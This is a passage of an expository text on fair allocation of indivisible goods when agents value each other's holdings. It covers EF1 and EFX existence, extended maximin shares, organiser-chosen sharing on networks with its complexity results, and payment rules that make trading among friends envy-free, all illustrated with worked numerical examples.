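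Now suppose Ben has the licence. If he also has a machine, removing it leaves the licence, which Cleo values at 24, so she needs five machines. Ana then has none and envies Cleo. If Ben has only the licence, Ana and Cleo must have three machines each to satisfy EFX between them. But Ben still envies Ana after one of her machines is removed, because the remaining two are worth 10 to him and his licence counts as only 8 against her. The same argument applies if Cleo has the licence, so no EFX allocation exists.

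Without externalities, three agents with additive valuations always have one.

### How much envy may remain

Aziz and colleagues found that an EF1 allocation always exists for three agents if all values are 0 or 1 and there are no *chores*, meaning that no agent prefers an item to go to someone else. Deligkas and colleagues showed that EF1 and EFX coincide for binary values, so an EFX allocation also exists in this case. They conjectured that EF1 allocations exist for any number of agents with binary values.

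In January 2026, Connor and colleagues disproved this. They showed that removing a number of items per pair of agents that grows like √n can always end all envy among n agents, and that in some cases no allocation does better. This is true even with binary values and no chores, and also when only one agent's goods affect anybody else.

EF1 is harder to achieve here because an agent may have no single favourite good. In round-robin picking, Ben takes the good he values most, which keeps him from envying anyone who picks after him. With externalities, the good that would keep him from envying Ana may do nothing to keep him from envying Cleo.

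Connor and colleagues instead divide the items so that bundles are balanced according to many valuations at once. Each bundle only has to be balanced for the 2(n − 1) comparisons that involve its owner. Results from discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly a set can be split by many measures at once, give an imbalance of about the square root of that number. If the bundles must remain acceptable whoever gets them, all n(n − 1) comparisons matter and the bound grows like n. This guarantee is weaker, but it lets the organiser assign the bundles by lot, so nobody gains by lying about their values.

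The lower bound uses pairs of agents who each care about one set of items. These agents can be nearly free of envy only if one particular bundle contains close to 1/n of the items in every set. This is impossible for some collections of sets, because every bundle misses that share by an amount that grows like √n for at least one set.

The proof of the negative result shows that √((n − 1)/2 − 1)/96 removals are necessary, a number that exceeds 1 only with more than 18,000 agents. Connor and colleagues leave open whether there is a small counterexample and up to how many agents an EF1 allocation always exists, so EF1 may always be possible in a group of ten friends.

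Deligkas and colleagues prove that deciding whether an EFX allocation exists is NP-complete with three agents and no chores. The problem is still NP-complete with many agents when there are only three types of items and six different values. If the numbers of agents and item types are both small, an integer program can decide whether an envy-free, EF1 or EFX allocation exists.

Envy-freeness can be hard to decide even with few items and binary values, because an agent may be content with no items, as in a friendship network. If two items may be removed when comparing agents, the problem is trivial when there are fewer items than agents, because the organiser can give each item to a different agent. Any two agents then have at most two items between them.

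Externalities also mean that maximising the product of the agents' values no longer guarantees EF1. In an example by Deligkas and colleagues, Ana, Ben and Cleo share four identical goods worth 1 each. Cleo gets the full value of everything Ben holds, and there are no other externalities. The product is largest, at 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, when Ana has one good, Ben three and Cleo none. But Ana still envies Ben after one of his goods is removed.

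### A guaranteed minimum

Ghodsi and colleagues guarantee each agent a minimum total value instead of limiting envy. Suppose an agent divides the goods into one bundle per person, and the others then distribute the bundles in the worst way for that agent. The agent's *extended maximin share* is the most value it can secure by choosing the division.

When two friends, Ana and Ben, divide one camera worth 10 to each of them, the ordinary max-min share is 0. If each friend gets half the value of the other's goods, the extended share is 5, because the worst outcome for Ben is that Ana has the camera. Giving it to either friend meets this standard, although the other still envies the owner. The *average share* is a stronger standard that takes the mean value over all possible owners, which is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 here. The friend without the camera gets only 5, which falls short of it.

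With two agents, cut-and-choose always gives both at least their extended share. With more agents, if each one's weight for its own goods is at least β, some allocation gives everyone at least β/2 of their extended share, and a fast method finds one that guarantees β/4. When β is 0.8, these guarantees are 40% and 20% of the extended share.

### Lending a good to one friend

In these models, friends benefit from each other's goods without anyone arranging it. In *On Improving Resource Allocations by Sharing*, Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2021) instead study an organiser who decides which friends share which goods. The goods already have owners, who lose nothing by sharing them. For example, a colleague who teaches another a skill still has it, and an office that lets its neighbours use its printer can still print.

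The model uses two networks. The *sharing graph* has mutual links between agents who can share, and the *attention graph* has one-way links from each agent to those it compares itself with. The owner of a good can share it with at most one neighbour in the sharing graph, and both then get its full value. Each agent can take part in only a limited number of sharings. If the limit is one, the agents who share form separate pairs, and each pair shares one good.

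Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan form a path in that order. Each compares themselves with their neighbours and can share goods with them, but may take part in at most one sharing. Ana has a camera worth 6 to everybody, Ben has a book worth 4, Cleo has a lamp worth 5, and Dan has nothing.

| Sharing | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Envious agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 | Ben, Dan |
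| Ana's camera with Ben | 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Ana, Cleo, Dan |
| Cleo's lamp with Dan | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Ben |
| both | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 | Ana, Cleo |

If Ana shares her camera with Ben, he has both the camera and the book, so she envies him, although she has lost nothing. No round of sharing removes all the envy in this example. The best choice is for Cleo to share her lamp with Dan, which leaves only Ben envious.

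An organiser who wanted the highest total value would choose both sharings, which add 6 + 5 = 11. An organiser who wanted to help the worst-off agent would also choose both, because together they raise the lowest value from 0 to 5. But two agents would be envious, the same number as before.

The goals also differ in difficulty. Finding the sharing with the highest total value is easy, because each pair of neighbours has a best good to share and the computer only has to choose the most valuable set of pairs. Raising the lowest value is also easy in most cases. Reducing the number of envious agents is harder, because a sharing that satisfies one agent can upset others. Bredereck and colleagues find the following:

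| Case | Reducing the number of envious agents |
|---|---|
| everyone can share with and compares themselves with everyone | NP-hard |
| same links for sharing and comparing, with fixed treewidth (such as a path or tree) | easy |
| identical valuations, everyone compares themselves with everyone | easy |
| identical valuations, everyone can share with everyone | NP-hard |
| few agents | fixed-parameter tractable |
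| fixed number of goods | easy |
| small bundles | NP-hard |

The two rows with identical valuations show that the networks play different roles. If everyone compares themselves with everyone, an agent is envy-free only if it has as much as anyone else. When each agent can take part in one sharing, an algorithm can try every possible highest value and compute how many agents can reach it. If the attention graph is arbitrary, each agent must match only the agents it compares itself with, and the problem is hard even when anyone can share with anyone. It is also NP-hard to decide whether sharing can satisfy the last envious agent.

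### Trading without an organiser

Agents can also exchange goods themselves. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) study this in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* for software agents that may lack a trusted central authority. Each agent starts with some goods and accepts only deals that benefit it. Trade without money can still lead to a non-dominated allocation, but some deals may have to involve many agents and goods at once.

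When agents can pay each other, those who gain from a deal can compensate those who lose, so a deal can benefit everyone involved exactly when it increases the sum of all agents' values. An agent's *utility* is the value of its goods minus what it has paid, and it envies another agent if it prefers that agent's goods and payments to its own.

Trade alone does not prevent envy, as an example in *Distributed Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* shows. Ana has a good that she values at 4 and Ben values at 7. She will sell it only for more than 4. After a sale, Ben would have 7 minus the price and Ana would have the price, so he would envy her at any price above 3.5, which includes every price she would accept.

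The solution is a payment before trading begins. Let W be the sum of all agents' values for their own goods, and n the number of agents.

1. At the start, each agent pays the value of its own goods minus W/n. Agents for whom this is negative receive money.
2. After each deal, each agent pays its own gain in value minus 1/n of the total gain.

After each step, every agent has a utility of W/n. In the example, Ana first pays Ben 2, half the value of her good. Selling the good to Ben then raises the total value by 3, so the price is set at 5.5 to give each of them a gain of 1.5. Both end up with a utility of 3.5, and neither envies the other.

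### Trading between friends

Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet (2007), in *Allocating Goods on a Graph to Eliminate Envy*, apply this method to networks of mutual friends, where a group can make a deal only if all its members are friends with one another. They prove that if the agents follow the payment rules and have *supermodular* valuations, any sequence of beneficial deals ends in a state where nobody envies a friend. Valuations are supermodular when a good adds at least as much value to a bundle as to any part of that bundle. For example, a left boot is worth more with the right one. Additive valuations are also supermodular.

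An example from the 2017 paper, with values tripled to avoid fractions, has two novels and two records. Ana is friends with Ben and Cleo, who don't know each other. Ana values each novel at 15 and records at 0, and Cleo values each record at 15 and novels at 0. Ben values each item at 12 and all four together at 54. At first Ana and Ben each have a novel and a record, and Cleo has nothing. Then Ana trades her record for Ben's novel.

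| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of first goods | 15 | 24 | 0 |
| First payment | 2 | 11 | −13 |
| Value of goods after the exchange | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| Second payment | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Utility | 18 | 18 | 18 |

No further deal between friends would increase the total, and nobody envies a friend. Cleo would envy Ben if they were friends, because his records and payments would give her 30 − 6 = 24.

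The proof compares two friends, i and j, after trading has ended. Giving both bundles to i cannot increase their total value, or they would have made that deal. With supermodular valuations, i values the combined bundle at least as much as the two bundles separately, so j must value its own bundle at least as much as i does. Both have utility W/n, and j's payments are based on j's own value for its bundle, so i could not get more than W/n by taking j's place.

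### What the payments require

This method requires supermodular valuations. Suppose Ana values a camera and a phone that also takes photos at 10 each, but both together at only 12. Ben values the camera at 6 and the phone at 7. Giving Ana the camera and Ben the phone yields the highest total value, 17. Each should have a utility of 8.5, so Ana pays Ben 1.5. But Ana envies Ben, because the phone and 1.5 would be worth 11.5 to her. Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that the payment rules cannot guarantee an envy-free result for any broader class of valuations.

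Payments must also go to agents outside the deal. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo form a path, nobody has paid anything yet, and Cleo values none of the goods. If Ana buys something from Ben and pays only him, Cleo envies him for the money. The payment rules avoid this by giving everybody an equal share of the gain. Agents therefore need to know how many people are in the network, even if they know only their friends.

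Another difficulty is that the starting payments can leave an agent worse off. Ben had to pay 11 before he had traded anything. Chevaleyre and colleagues justify the payments by assuming that the initial allocation is random, so nobody has a right to what they happen to hold. The argument would be less convincing for people who already own their goods.

A missing link can also prevent a good from reaching the person who values it most. If Ana and Cleo are both friends with Ben but not with each other, and Ana holds a good that she values at 1, Ben at 0 and Cleo at 100, it stays with Ana, because Ben won't pay for it and Cleo can't trade with her. No one envies a friend, but the total value is 99 below the maximum.

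In a path of five agents with ten goods, trade can take as many as 4,092 deals to end. With additive valuations, deals that move one good at a time between two friends are enough. If agents don't make the starting payments, deciding whether some beneficial deal would reduce envy is NP-complete, even if each agent wants only one particular bundle.

### One camera and three friends

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are all friends, each values a camera at 10, and Ana has it. Ben and Cleo envy her.

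If Ana and her friend both get the full value of a camera while Ana holds it, the camera causes no envy between them. This depends on the camera and their friendship, so an organiser cannot bring it about by choosing an allocation. To account for such benefits, the organiser needs to know how much each agent values each good under each possible owner. For ten agents and 30 goods, that is 3,000 values instead of 300.

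If Ana can share the camera with one friend and chooses Ben, they both have 10 and Cleo envies them. Sharing leaves one agent envious instead of two. This works only if Ana is willing to share and two people can use the good without getting in each other's way, which rules out a concert ticket.

If the friends can pay each other, Ana keeps the camera and gives Ben and Cleo 3.33 each, which leaves all three with a utility of 3.33. This works for any number of friends, and for a ticket too. But Ana must have the money, so payments may not help an heir who receives a house and has no savings. The friends must also report their values truthfully. The scale of Ana's values makes no difference without payments, but with payments the values are amounts of money, so doubling hers would double what she owes her friends.
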